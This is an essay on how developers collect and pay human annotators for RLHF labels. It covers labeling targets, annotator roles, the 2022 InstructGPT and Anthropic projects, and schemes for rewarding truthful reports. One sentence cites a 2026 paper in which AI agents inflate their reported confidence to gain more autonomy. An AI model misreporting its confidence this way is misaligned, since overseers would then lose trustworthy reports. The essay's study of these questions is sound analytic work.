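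Another reply is to have someone inspect the result. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome of CEV and say only yes or no. But an outcome can be shocking without being wrong. He notes that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and Arbital gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks rejecting a good future because it lacked glorious deaths in battle. A check could catch a technical error that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it also tempts the person checking to override whatever they dislike. A developer who discards labels that look unreflective faces the same temptation, and if the developer gives in, the model will learn the developer's policy as if it were what people would value on reflection.

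Gabriel would look for fair principles that people can accept despite their different values, rather than for the true morality. Even if someone found the true morality, he argues, evidence and reason would probably not persuade everyone else, and building it into powerful technology could become a form of domination. One of his suggestions borrows John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what people would choose if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or place in society. A labeling form could ask annotators how a chatbot should discuss immigration if they didn't know their own politics or whether they were a citizen or a would-be migrant. Annotators may still answer from their usual politics. The developer can look for this by comparing the gap between left-wing and right-wing annotators' answers with and without the veil, although a smaller gap would show only that they agree more.

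A developer could also claim an idealized answer only where reflection would lead people to agree. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would want to avoid being killed by a runaway AI, but people might never agree about pizza toppings, so a friendly AI should prevent the deaths and not interfere with the toppings. On how many immigrants a country should admit, this approach favors the even-handed answer, which leaves the decision to the user. A convinced partisan will reply that everyone would agree with her if they thought about it long enough. She may be right, but her opponents can say the same, and neither side can prove it to the developer.

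### Deliberation before labeling

A developer could also have annotators do some of the reflecting. Gabriel describes a "democratic" approach to choosing AI's principles through discussion, voting and civic engagement. For labels, this would mean giving annotators the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, letting them question experts and each other, and then collecting their labels. CEV offers some support for this, since Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate what people would become if they grew up together and argued with each other, rather than what each would become alone.

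The jury calculation shows that discussion can make the group less accurate even if it makes each annotator more accurate. Suppose discussion raises the accuracy of nine annotators from 60% to 70% each, but also persuades them all to give the same answer every time. The group is then right 70% of the time, compared with 73% if they had not discussed and had made independent errors. If they reached 70% accuracy and still made independent errors, their majority would be right 90% of the time. It therefore seems best to have annotators discuss the arguments but label without seeing each other's answers. Their errors would still be less independent than without discussion, because they would all have heard the same arguments and perhaps the same persuasive speaker.

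It is hard to tell whether deliberation has worked. Annotators will probably agree more afterward, but they would also agree more if one of them had talked the rest into a mistake. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so a discussion may create the view it seems to uncover. It adds that preferences exist at several levels and that it is unclear which level has authority. An annotator might want a refusal when she first reads the immigration answer, favor open debate after an hour's discussion, and want the refusal again a month later. The developer can't assume that her support for open debate is her real view just because it followed a discussion.

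The objection about imported values also applies here, since somebody has to write the briefing and choose the experts. But annotators and outsiders can read and dispute a briefing, which they can't do with a developer's private guess about what people would think. The developer should record labels before and after the discussion so that anyone can see what changed.

The developer could also ask opponents and supporters of immigration to write separate briefings, and randomly assign each annotator to read one. If both groups of annotators give the same labels, that is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on who wrote the briefing, though both briefings could share a false assumption. If the labels differ by briefing, the developer should not claim to know what its annotators would value on reflection.

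## When a project leaves its goal unstated or mixes several

Many projects never decide what their labels are for, or they choose one purpose when they hire annotators and another when they combine the labels. Coyne surveyed well-known papers on RLHF and found that they give annotators three different roles, generally without defending the choice or even distinguishing the roles.

### Three roles for annotators

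A project may use annotators to apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. The annotators should then answer as they think the designers would, and a designer who disagrees with a label can overrule it.

Annotators can also supply evidence about something the designers don't know, either a fact, such as whether a claim about wages is true, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. In Coyne's view, a designer who ignores such labels because she disagrees with them is being irrational, since the labels give her a reason to change her mind.

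Finally, annotators can have authority to decide how the model should behave. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if it thinks those decisions are mistaken. He doubts a lone annotator could have such authority. A group might, if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has consented to its decisions.

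The table sets out what Coyne thinks each role requires, with questions adapted to the even-handed answer about immigration.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Would our company call this harmful? | Compare them with the designers' own labels and with each other | A single yes or no is usually enough |
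| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this claim about wages true? | Compare them with each other | A single yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither comparison is suitable | Keep the percentage who said yes |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot be allowed to say this? | Neither comparison is suitable | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

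Suppose 45 of 100 annotators call the immigration answer harmful. If their job is to extend the designers' judgment, the majority label of "not harmful" is the result and the other 45 labels are noise. If their labels are evidence of what a community thinks, the 45% is the finding, and keeping only the majority label discards it.

The sincere answer depends on the question, so the annotator who thinks restriction is unjust may have to say no when asked about the company's view or most people's. Her wish to stop the immigration answer is relevant to only one question in the table, the one about what the chatbot should be allowed to say.

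### How the roles match the three targets

Coyne's roles correspond only partly to alignment targets, because the roles explain why a developer should listen to annotators, while a target specifies what the model should match.

Extension is closest to a policy target, but designers' opinions can differ from their written policy. If the designers dislike an answer that their guidelines allow, an annotator who extends their judgment should reject it, while one who applies the guidelines should accept it. An annotator with a written policy can also point out that a designer has misread it.

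Labels used as evidence suit a preference target if they are evidence of a community's views, and an idealized target if they are evidence of an independent fact.

Authority doesn't correspond to any of the targets, because it concerns who decides rather than what the model should match. A representative group could vote on individual answers or on a whole policy. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne discusses, an outside body chooses the principles and an AI applies them.

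Annotators with this authority would also have a better claim to act strategically, as voters are free to do, than annotators hired only to report their preferences.

### Two projects from 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. To select them, the researchers had candidates flag sensitive text, including political material, and rank several answers to the same prompt. They compared the results with their own labels and applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. They also wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. For these reasons, they say they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

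Ouyang and colleagues' project did not have a single stated goal, even though Coyne treats it as a clear case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues list their own preferences as only one of several influences, alongside those of the labelers and of OpenAI's customers. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the target as the user's inferred intention.

Anthropic took a different approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say they didn't aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let workers interpret the words as they saw fit. For one dataset, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For a second, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply.

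The researchers selected workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations rather than for agreement with anyone. They later compared some of the workers' labels with their own and found that only about 63% matched. Coyne classes the project under evidence because the researchers had hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking.

However, the researchers found that about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. A single prolific worker with strong views on immigration could therefore have noticeably affected how the model discussed it.

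Suppose the annotator who objects to the even-handed immigration answer compares it with a refusal and chooses the refusal. If InstructGPT's researchers preferred the even-handed answer, she would be deviating from the standard they wanted her to apply. They had told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, and a refusal doesn't help the user.

For the final evaluations, the researchers told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, except when an answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. Under this rule, the annotator should still rank the even-handed answer above the refusal if she thinks the answer is slightly harmful, but not if she thinks it is very harmful. So her conviction could affect her ranking even if she followed the rule exactly.

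The screening test might not have kept her out either. Suppose a tenth of the test items were about immigration, and she disagreed with the researchers on all of them but agreed on 85% of the rest. Her overall agreement would be 76.5%, just above the cutoff.

On Anthropic's project, her label would be acceptable in the harmlessness data. The researchers had asked which reply was more harmful and let her decide what "harmful" meant, so she could sincerely choose the even-handed reply as the more harmful one. In the helpfulness data, the same conviction could lead her to misreport. If she thought the even-handed reply was more helpful but chose the refusal to keep the model away from the subject, she would be answering falsely.

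Even Anthropic's workers were not completely free to decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Bai and colleagues told them that lying isn't helpful, suggested that they could treat factual inaccuracy as harmful, and discussed difficult cases with a select group on Slack. If an annotator had asked there about immigration, everyone who read the researcher's reply could have treated it as policy on a question that had been left open.

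### When the instructions say only "harmless"

Some projects ask annotators whether an answer is harmless without telling them whose standard to apply. The annotator thinks the immigration answer is harmful and labels it "harmful", though she doubts that the company or most other people would agree. Her label is sincere if she understood the question to be about her own opinion, but a misreport if she understood it to be about the company's.

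She may not have had either meaning in mind. People can fill in a form without deciding exactly what every word means, and then there may be no fact about which question she was answering. If the developer asked her afterward, she might pick whichever meaning made her label look reasonable. Coyne suggests that an annotator in this position might not even be able to describe the dilemma.

The developer can't settle the matter either, because without a chosen goal it has nothing to compare her label with. A written policy would let it call the label an error without knowing her motive. If the goal were to collect annotators' own preferences, it would at least know that a sincere label should express hers.

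A partisan annotator can exploit this ambiguity by applying her own standard to answers she dislikes and the company's standard to answers she likes. Each label would be defensible under some meaning of "harmless", but she would be choosing the meaning to get the result she wanted.

Honest annotators can also produce misleading data. Suppose 100 annotators all think the immigration answer is harmful and know that the company disagrees. If half give their own opinion and half give the company's, the developer sees a 50-50 split, even though all 100 agree about whether the answer is harmful and about what the company thinks. Coyne calls this "fragmentation" and thinks it may partly explain why annotators in RLHF projects so often disagree. This is plausible because agreement in the earlier hate-speech experiment was far higher with detailed guidelines than with a one-line definition.

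Coyne's example of fragmentation is OpenAI's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". This is a little unfair, because the instructions also define all three words and explain how to trade them off. The instructions are ambiguous about borderline cases, for which Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This is a question about personal preference, so an annotator who answered it based on her politics would be following the instructions.

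OpenAI at first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped this vague question because its researchers decided that it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group or contained violence. These are easier to answer consistently, although a label for outputs "inappropriate" for a customer assistant left plenty of room for opinion.

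### Combining roles

Coyne considers it inconsistent to mix extension and authority. A group can represent the public only if it is free to disagree with the designers, and it loses that freedom if the designers hire people who agree with them or overrule those who don't.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the labels would have to follow two standards at once. Coyne allows an exception when the designers want to follow an outside standard. If the designers want "harmful" to mean whatever immigrants find insulting, annotators best extend the designers' judgment by reporting what immigrants find insulting.

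Evidence and authority are the easiest to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts choose jurors at random. But a member of a representative panel may feel torn between seeking the truth and speaking for people like her.

Coyne calls it "self-defeat" when parts of a project work against each other. Suppose 40% of a population considers the immigration answer harmful, and a developer who wants to measure that share screens annotators for agreement with its researchers, who consider the answer harmless. If 90% of the people who share the researchers' view pass, but only 30% of the others do, only 18% of the annotators will consider the answer harmful. The developer would then badly underestimate how much of the population considers it harmful,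 even if every label were sincere.

Coyne finds minor cases of self-defeat in both 2022 projects. OpenAI asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech, which he thinks belongs to the evidence role. But the researchers wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, so this looks like the exception he allows. His criticism of Anthropic's Slack channel is stronger. If the researchers wanted independent judgments, discussing hard cases with the workers made them less independent, though Coyne grants the discussions may have been necessary in practice.

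The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers doesn't show how much of their disagreement came from different values. The largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from individual slips or quirks, which tend to cancel out when a model learns from many people. The comparison used only about 320 examples, and Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was poor.

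### Splitting the labels

Coyne's main proposal is that developers divide the task into separate questions, rather than ask for one overall judgment, and give annotators the role that suits each question.

For the immigration answer, economists could check the claims about wages and housing, and a representative sample could say whether the wording is offensive. The company could choose the tone, since Coyne thinks designers' rights in their product give them a strong claim to decide its style. He assigns politically controversial questions to authority, so a panel representing the public could decide whether the chatbot should discuss immigration at all.

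The annotator's belief that restriction is unjust would then have a proper role in the panel's decision, but it has no bearing on whether a wage figure is accurate. If she marks a correct figure as false, the developer can show that she is wrong without asking about her politics.

Splitting a question also gives a partisan more questions to lie about. Someone who cares only about the outcome can deny a premise she believes, as in the border sketch example. The separate answers may also produce a different verdict from the one honest people would give if asked for a verdict directly, as happened when researchers broke dress codes and forum rules into factual questions.

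Someone also has to decide which role suits which question, and that decision can itself be controversial. Coyne says that evidence is the wrong role where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Someone who believes there is a right answer about immigration will deny that the issue fits this description, and will want annotators with good moral judgment instead of a representative panel. Coyne acknowledges that the choice is effectively metaethical, meaning it depends on what kind of thing moral standards are.

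Anthropic had already partly split the task by collecting helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately. In its follow-up project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), the company trained its initial models on human labels for helpfulness alone and used AI feedback for harmlessness. It therefore no longer used a separate dataset of workers' opinions about what counts as harmful.

### Who sets the weights

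After splitting the labels, a developer still has to combine the results. Suppose one reward model scores the immigration answer 2 points above a refusal for helpfulness, and another scores it 1.5 points below the refusal for harmlessness. If harmlessness has weight $w$, the answer's overall lead is

$$2 - 1.5w$$

The answer wins by half a point with a weight of 1 and loses by a full point with a weight of 2, although no annotator has changed a label.

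Bai and colleagues faced a similar choice when they trained a single reward model on both datasets. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the labels, and they multiplied the harmlessness part of it by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on the helpfulness labels by 7.4% for the smallest model but by only 1.5% for the largest, so large models can learn both sets of labels fairly well whatever the value of $\lambda$. But these figures measure how well a model predicts each set of labels, not which set should take priority when an answer is both helpful and harmful.

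Bai and colleagues report that by adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, they could train models that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or models that nearly always engaged with them. How a model handles a question about immigration could easily depend more on the researchers' choice of balance than on any annotator's politics.

Coyne admits that his proposal leaves the weighting unresolved. He replies that anyone who combines several judgments into one reward is already weighting them, and that developers can ask whether extension, evidence or authority should settle the weights. This is true, but somebody has to choose among those three roles, and at present the developer does. Any developer could make a modest improvement by writing down its rule, as OpenAI did for trading helpfulness against harmlessness, so that other people can object to it.

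### Claiming public input while keeping control

Coyne's remaining failure mode is "misattribution", in which a developer misdescribes how its labeling process works. A company could announce that the public had decided how its chatbot discusses immigration, when the company had picked the annotators, written the questions, removed people who disagreed and set the weights. If the chatbot then caused harm, the company could seem to share the blame with the public despite having kept nearly all the control, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

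Neither of the 2022 projects claimed a public mandate. Ouyang and colleagues say they are not presenting their researchers, labelers or customers as the right source of preferences. Bai and colleagues criticize private companies for making such decisions opaquely, under governance that gives power to people with a financial interest. They suggest that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create the data instead.

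Coyne argues that annotators could have real authority over a developer even though it hires them and designs their task. Governments set up independent agencies and then keep their distance, and developers could do the same. But an independent agency usually has a law behind it, and a minister who ignores its decisions risks a public fight, while a developer can delete labels it doesn't like without anyone outside knowing.

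A developer's claim to public authority therefore deserves little credit unless the developer committed to the result in advance and lets outsiders see the labels and the weights. The best evidence would be a company that argued for one behavior, lost the vote, and released a model that behaved as the voters chose.

A developer that wants to keep control can also say so. Coyne points out that extension leaves responsibility with the developer, which may be better than a process where nobody is clearly responsible for the harm a model causes.

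## Why paying for truthful answers does not settle the question

A developer that has decided what its labels are for still needs annotators to answer honestly. Economists have designed payment schemes under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. These schemes reward a sincere answer to whatever question the developer asked, so they can't show whether the developer asked the right one. Most of them also assume that annotators care only about their pay, which may not be true of someone with strong political convictions.

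### Paying against a known answer

Paying for truthful answers is simplest when someone will eventually learn the answer, as with a weather forecast. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected payment only by stating the probability she believes.

Suppose a developer's staff have decided whether an even-handed answer about immigration is harmful under their guidelines, and have kept the verdict to themselves. An annotator states the probability $r$ that they marked it "harmful". Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, she receives

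$$S = -(r - \omega)^2$$

where $\omega$ is 1 if the staff marked it "harmful" and 0 if they didn't. (The developer can add a fixed sum so that she never owes money.) If she believes the probability is 30%, she can expect −0.21 from saying so, −0.25 from saying 50% and −0.30 from saying zero. For any belief $p$, her expected score is $-(r-p)^2 - p(1-p)$, which is highest when $r = p$.

On a form with only two boxes, a flat bonus for matching the staff's verdict has the same effect, because the annotator earns most by ticking the box she thinks is more likely to match. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) point out in *Peer Truth Serum* that honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning it pays best whatever other people report.

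### Paying against other annotators' answers

When nobody has a verified answer, a developer could pay annotators for agreeing with each other. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) uses a game to show the flaw in this approach. Two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx will write only "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. An annotator with an unusual opinion would similarly hide it, because other annotators probably don't share it.

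Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed peer prediction to fix this. It pays an annotator according to how well her label predicts a colleague's label, whether or not the two match. Their example uses product ratings, but the same numbers work for labels. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of two kinds of answers. Annotators find 85% of the first kind acceptable and 45% of the second, so they find 65% acceptable overall.

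An annotator who finds an answer harmful should suspect it is of the second kind. But she should still expect a 54% chance that a random colleague would call it "not harmful", so if the developer paid for agreement, she would earn more on average by lying.

Peer prediction instead proceeds as follows:

1. The annotator reports a label.
2. Software uses her label to calculate how likely a colleague is to choose each label. If she reports "harmful", it gives "not harmful" a probability of 54%. If she reports "not harmful", it gives "not harmful" 71%.
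3. The software looks up what a randomly chosen colleague actually reported and pays her more if it had given that label a high probability.

With a logarithmic scoring rule, her payment is

$$\alpha \ln g(\text{colleague's label} \mid \text{her label}) + k$$

where $g$ is the probability from step 2, $\alpha$ converts points into money, and $k$ is a constant that keeps the payment positive. Leaving out $\alpha$ and $k$, an annotator who finds the answer harmful can expect 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46, or about −0.69 points, if she says so. If she falsely reports "not harmful", she can expect about −0.76. (Miller and colleagues round earlier and get −0.75.) Honesty therefore earns her about 0.07 points more, even though most of her colleagues probably disagree with her.

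She doesn't have to do this arithmetic, but she has to trust the software's probabilities and believe that her colleagues are honest. Honesty is therefore only a Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is best for her as long as the others are honest too.

The developer also needs to know how annotators' labels correlate, which is harder when their politics differ. Miller and colleagues note that fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies will rate the same films differently, so the scheme's operator has to model the types of raters. On immigration, a "harmful" label from a left-wing annotator may predict something different from the same label from a conservative. Standard peer prediction assumes that everyone draws the same conclusions from what they see, and Faltings and colleagues say they know of no scenario in which that assumption is reasonable.

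### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Dražen Prelec published a scheme that doesn't require the developer to know these probabilities. The Bayesian truth serum asks each annotator for her own answer and for her prediction of what percentage of annotators will give each answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The score for choosing answer $k$ is

$$\ln \frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

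where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of annotators who chose it and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (The geometric mean of $n$ numbers is the $n$th root of their product.) A second score rewards accurate predictions. An annotator who predicted the share $y_k$ for each answer receives

$$\sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln \frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

which is zero if her predictions were exactly right and negative otherwise.

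Suppose 30% of annotators call the even-handed answer about immigration "harmful", and everyone had predicted 20%. Those who chose "harmful" earn ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. Those who chose "not harmful" earn ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Everyone also loses about 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction, which leaves the sincere minority earning much more than the majority.

The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An annotator who finds the answer harmful will therefore tend to think this opinion is more common than her colleagues suppose, so she should expect the average prediction to underestimate how many people share it. A colleague who finds the answer acceptable should expect the same about his opinion.

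Honest answers earn more only on average. In this example, a partisan who ticked "harmful" without believing it would also have earned 0.41, because the software can score only her answer, not her belief. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) add in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is an equilibrium of the truth serum only with infinitely many respondents, a condition that a developer with five labels per item does not come close to meeting.

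### The same formula for different goals

The truth serum pays the 30% just as much if the answer is not harmful under the developer's written policy, because the payment formula does not take the policy into account. This suits a developer who wants to know what annotators themselves consider harmful, and the scheme may even draw out opinions that people would otherwise hide. But a developer who wants annotators to apply the policy is paying extra for incorrect labels.

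The question could instead be, "Do our guidelines count this answer as harmful?" An annotator who thinks restricting immigration is unjust may know that the guidelines don't. Suppose only 4% of annotators say yes, and the average prediction was 8%. Answering yes now earns ln(0.04/0.08), or about −0.69, and answering no earns about 0.04. The formula is the same, but her sincere answer no longer depends on her conviction, and she loses money if she answers from that conviction instead of the guidelines.

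However, even with the new question, the scheme doesn't test whether annotators understood the guidelines. If 30% of annotators misread them and everyone had predicted 20%, those annotators would earn 0.41, the same as they would for an insight that was equally common and equally underestimated.

The same problem arises if the developer wants to know what people would value on reflection. It could ask annotators whether they would find the answer harmful if they knew all the relevant facts. If 30% believe a false rumor about how such answers affect readers, and their colleagues underestimate how many believe it, the truth serum will pay the believers well for a sincere mistake. Peer prediction can also reward shared mistakes, since the answers of two people who believe the same rumor help predict each other.

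### When influence is worth more than pay

These schemes compare the pay from honesty with the pay from lying, but an annotator may also care about what the developer does with her answer. Lehmann's review explicitly states the usual assumption that the respondent cares only about the reward, not about how the information is used. In a footnote, he gives the example of an adviser whose political beliefs lead him to try to influence a policymaker's decision, and says that such cases need different mechanisms.

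Without that assumption, an annotator who wants to change the model gains by misreporting when

$$V \cdot \Delta > L$$

Here $V$ is the value in money that she places on the model behaving as she wants, $\Delta$ is how much her false labels raise the chance of that, and $L$ is the pay she expects to lose by giving them. Any dislike of lying adds to the right-hand side. Since $L$ is the loss she expects, a payment scheme she doesn't understand may not deter her at all.

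Suppose an annotator would pay $1,000 to stop a chatbot from giving even-handed answers about immigration, and one false label raises her chance of success by one in a million. That label is worth a tenth of a cent to her. If each point in the peer-prediction scheme is worth a dollar, reporting "harmful" when her honest answer is "not harmful" costs her about 6.5 cents, so she should tell the truth.

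The result can differ for someone who labels a lot of data, like the 20 or so workers who produced most of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Suppose an annotator labels 300 answers about immigration, and mislabeling all of them would add 5% to the chance of changing the model. That added chance is worth $50 to her, but she would lose only about $19 in pay, because she can answer honestly about everything else.

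The developer could pay more per point. Miller and colleagues propose increasing $\alpha$ until the reward for honest reporting outweighs any outside interest up to a limit that the designer chooses. Paying $3 per point instead of $1 would be enough here, because the lies would cost her about $58. But the developer doesn't know which annotators are partisans or which topics they care about, so it would have to offer the higher rate much more widely. Miller and colleagues also warn that higher payments might lead people to put more effort into each rating than the rating is worth.

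A moral conviction can also be worth much more to an annotator than a selfish interest. If she thinks that changing the chatbot would do each of its 10 million users 10 cents' worth of good, and she cares about them as much as herself, the change is worth $1 million to her. A one-in-a-million chance of causing it is worth a dollar, more than ten times what the lie costs her. The same arithmetic can justify an altruist's decision to vote in a large election.

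A related problem arises in surveys about private matters. In *Buying Private Data without Verification*, Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018) imagine a researcher who wants to know how many professors have AIDS and can't check their answers. Respondents care about what the published result and the payments might reveal about them. If there is no upper limit on how much people might mind this loss of privacy, no finite payment will get everyone to take part truthfully. Ghosh and colleagues address this by adding random noise to the result and the payments, so that one person's answer barely affects either. A developer could similarly reduce $\Delta$ by giving each label less influence, but would then learn less from an honest annotator.

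### Why small exaggerations are cheap

Higher pay can stop an annotator from giving a false answer when she is sure of the true one. It is less effective when she is unsure or when the form allows degrees. Suppose she reports a probability $r$ that an answer is harmful, the developer pays her by the Brier score at a rate of $\alpha$ dollars per point, and moving her report from 0 to 1 would influence the model by an amount worth $w$ dollars to her. If she believes the probability is $p$, she chooses $r$ to maximize

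$$-\alpha (r-p)^2 + w r$$

and the best choice is

$$r = p + \frac{w}{2\alpha}$$

as long as this is no more than 1. If $p$ is 0.10, $\alpha$ is $1 and $w$ is 40 cents, she reports 0.30. The exaggeration costs her 4 cents in expected pay and gains her 8 cents' worth of influence. Doubling the pay halves the exaggeration, but no finite payment eliminates it, because a tiny lie costs almost nothing while the influence it buys is proportional to its size.

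*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives a distortion of the same form for AI agents that report their confidence and gain more autonomy by sounding sure. The mathematics doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI is reporting.

A choice between two labels rules out small exaggerations, but annotators can still misreport borderline cases with little loss of pay. Suppose an annotator earns a $1 bonus for matching the staff's verdict. If she is 95% sure that they marked an answer "not harmful", choosing "harmful" costs her 90 cents on average. If she is only 51% sure, it costs her 2 cents. The bonus therefore discourages misreporting in clear cases but gives her little reason not to follow her convictions in doubtful ones, which may be common on value-laden questions.

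Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove a more general limit. In their example, a city asks experts how likely a hurricane is in the next five years and uses the answers to decide how much to spend on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company gains from a high estimate, while one whose property would lose value gains from a low one. The city can pay the experts after it sees whether a hurricane came. For some beliefs that the experts could hold, the decision will still differ from the one their honest beliefs would have produced by at least

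$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

where $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the experts' combined stakes in the decision, $\beta$ is the city's budget for paying them, and the sensitivity measures how strongly the decision responds to their beliefs. The sensitivity is zero only if the city ignores the experts entirely. So no finite budget can rule out manipulation if the experts have any influence at all.

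If the city multiplies the experts' average estimate by a number $\ell$ to set its spending, the limit becomes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\ell^2}{n}$$

for $n$ experts. Doubling the budget halves the limit, and halving $\ell$ divides it by four. Wüthrich and colleagues design a payment rule that comes close to this limit by concentrating the rewards where the decision is most sensitive to the reports.

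They also suggest adding experts, which would help a developer if the new experts had no stake in the model. But if each new expert's conviction is as strong as the others', $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $n$, and with a fixed budget the two increases cancel out.

Misreporting is easier to prevent when it comes from bribes than when it comes from conviction. Under the same payment rule, a large enough budget makes bribing the experts unprofitable for a rational company, and the city can then get exactly the decision it wanted. A developer might therefore be able to make buying labels unprofitable for a lobbying group, even though it couldn't use payments to deter annotators who act on principle.

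These results hold only if there is a limit on the stakes and everyone can later observe the outcome. Everyone can see whether a hurricane comes, but no later event will reveal whether an annotator sincerely found an answer harmful. Wüthrich and colleagues say they know of no peer-prediction model that handles outside stakes.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Another weakness of schemes that compare annotators with each other is that honesty is rarely their only equilibrium. If all the annotators in the peer-prediction example above mark everything "not harmful", the software always gives "not harmful" a probability of 71%, and that label always occurs. Each label therefore earns ln 0.71, or about −0.34 points, while honest annotators average only about −0.63. No annotator would score higher by being the first to label honestly, and the developer learns nothing from the labels.

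If everyone marks everything "harmful" instead, each label earns about −0.77. This is less than honesty earns, but it is still an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to "not harmful" alone would earn about −1.24. Partisans might therefore keep marking everything "harmful", even though they would earn more if they were all honest.

Kong and colleagues show how to fix this when there are two possible labels. They choose the scoring rule carefully and change the scheme slightly so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. This gives annotators who want money a reason to settle on honesty, but it doesn't help with those who would accept less money to change the model, because the payments don't account for how much they value that change.

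People do find the uninformative equilibria in practice. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, a repeated game with several players in real time. Kong and colleagues recount that the participants came from Mechanical Turk and received either peer-prediction payments or a flat reward. Players who received peer-prediction payments coordinated on answers that carried no information, while most of those paid a flat reward were consistently truthful. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer-prediction schemes may do harm when answering honestly takes no more effort than answering strategically.

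Kong and colleagues point out that reporting the truth took participants almost no effort, so a flat reward gave them little reason to be careless. The researchers told them only the payoffs, not that honesty was an equilibrium, whereas a real developer would encourage honesty. Repeated play may also have made coordination easier than it would be for annotators who work alone. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that people will choose a truthful equilibrium.

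Lehmann describes a more encouraging result from an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2021). They recruited 1,284 people through Prolific, another online platform, for ten forecasting tasks and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received no reward for accuracy, one was scored against actual outcomes, and one learned that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a separate set of proven forecasters. The last group made significantly more accurate forecasts than the group with no reward for accuracy.

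Participants may have done well because they expected the proven forecasters to be close to the truth. Annotators wouldn't agree on who the experts are when judging whether an answer about immigration is harmful. A developer that chose a reference group would be choosing whose opinion counts, and its annotators would learn to predict that group's answers.

Lehmann reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding truthfulness when answers can't be verified and finds the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". He doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He mainly blames their complexity, since a reward can't influence people who don't understand how to earn it.

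### Test items with known answers

A developer with a written policy can reasonably reply that it doesn't need any of these schemes. It can have its staff label some items in advance, mix them in with the rest, and pay or dismiss annotators based on how well they match the staff's labels. This avoids multiple equilibria, and it doesn't require the developer to know how annotators' opinions are correlated or the annotators to like the policy.

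The developer doesn't have to check many items either. Lehmann notes that honesty remains a dominant strategy when checks are unlikely, because a small chance of a check shrinks every expected reward by the same factor. This is true of annotators who care only about pay, but if they also care about the model, the size of the penalty matters. If 5% of items are tests and failing one costs $2, a false label that would certainly fail a test costs the annotator 10 cents on average. If failing means dismissal and the loss of $2,000 in future work, the same label costs $100 on average. Few annotators would value the influence of one label that highly, so the threat of dismissal can probably make most of them follow a policy, whatever their convictions.

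But this works only if partisans can't tell which items are tests, since otherwise they could follow the policy on those items alone. The developer can prevent this by choosing which items to check after annotators have labeled them. Lehmann similarly suggests that people predicting which of ten scientific studies will replicate have a reason to be honest about all ten if researchers might repeat at least one.

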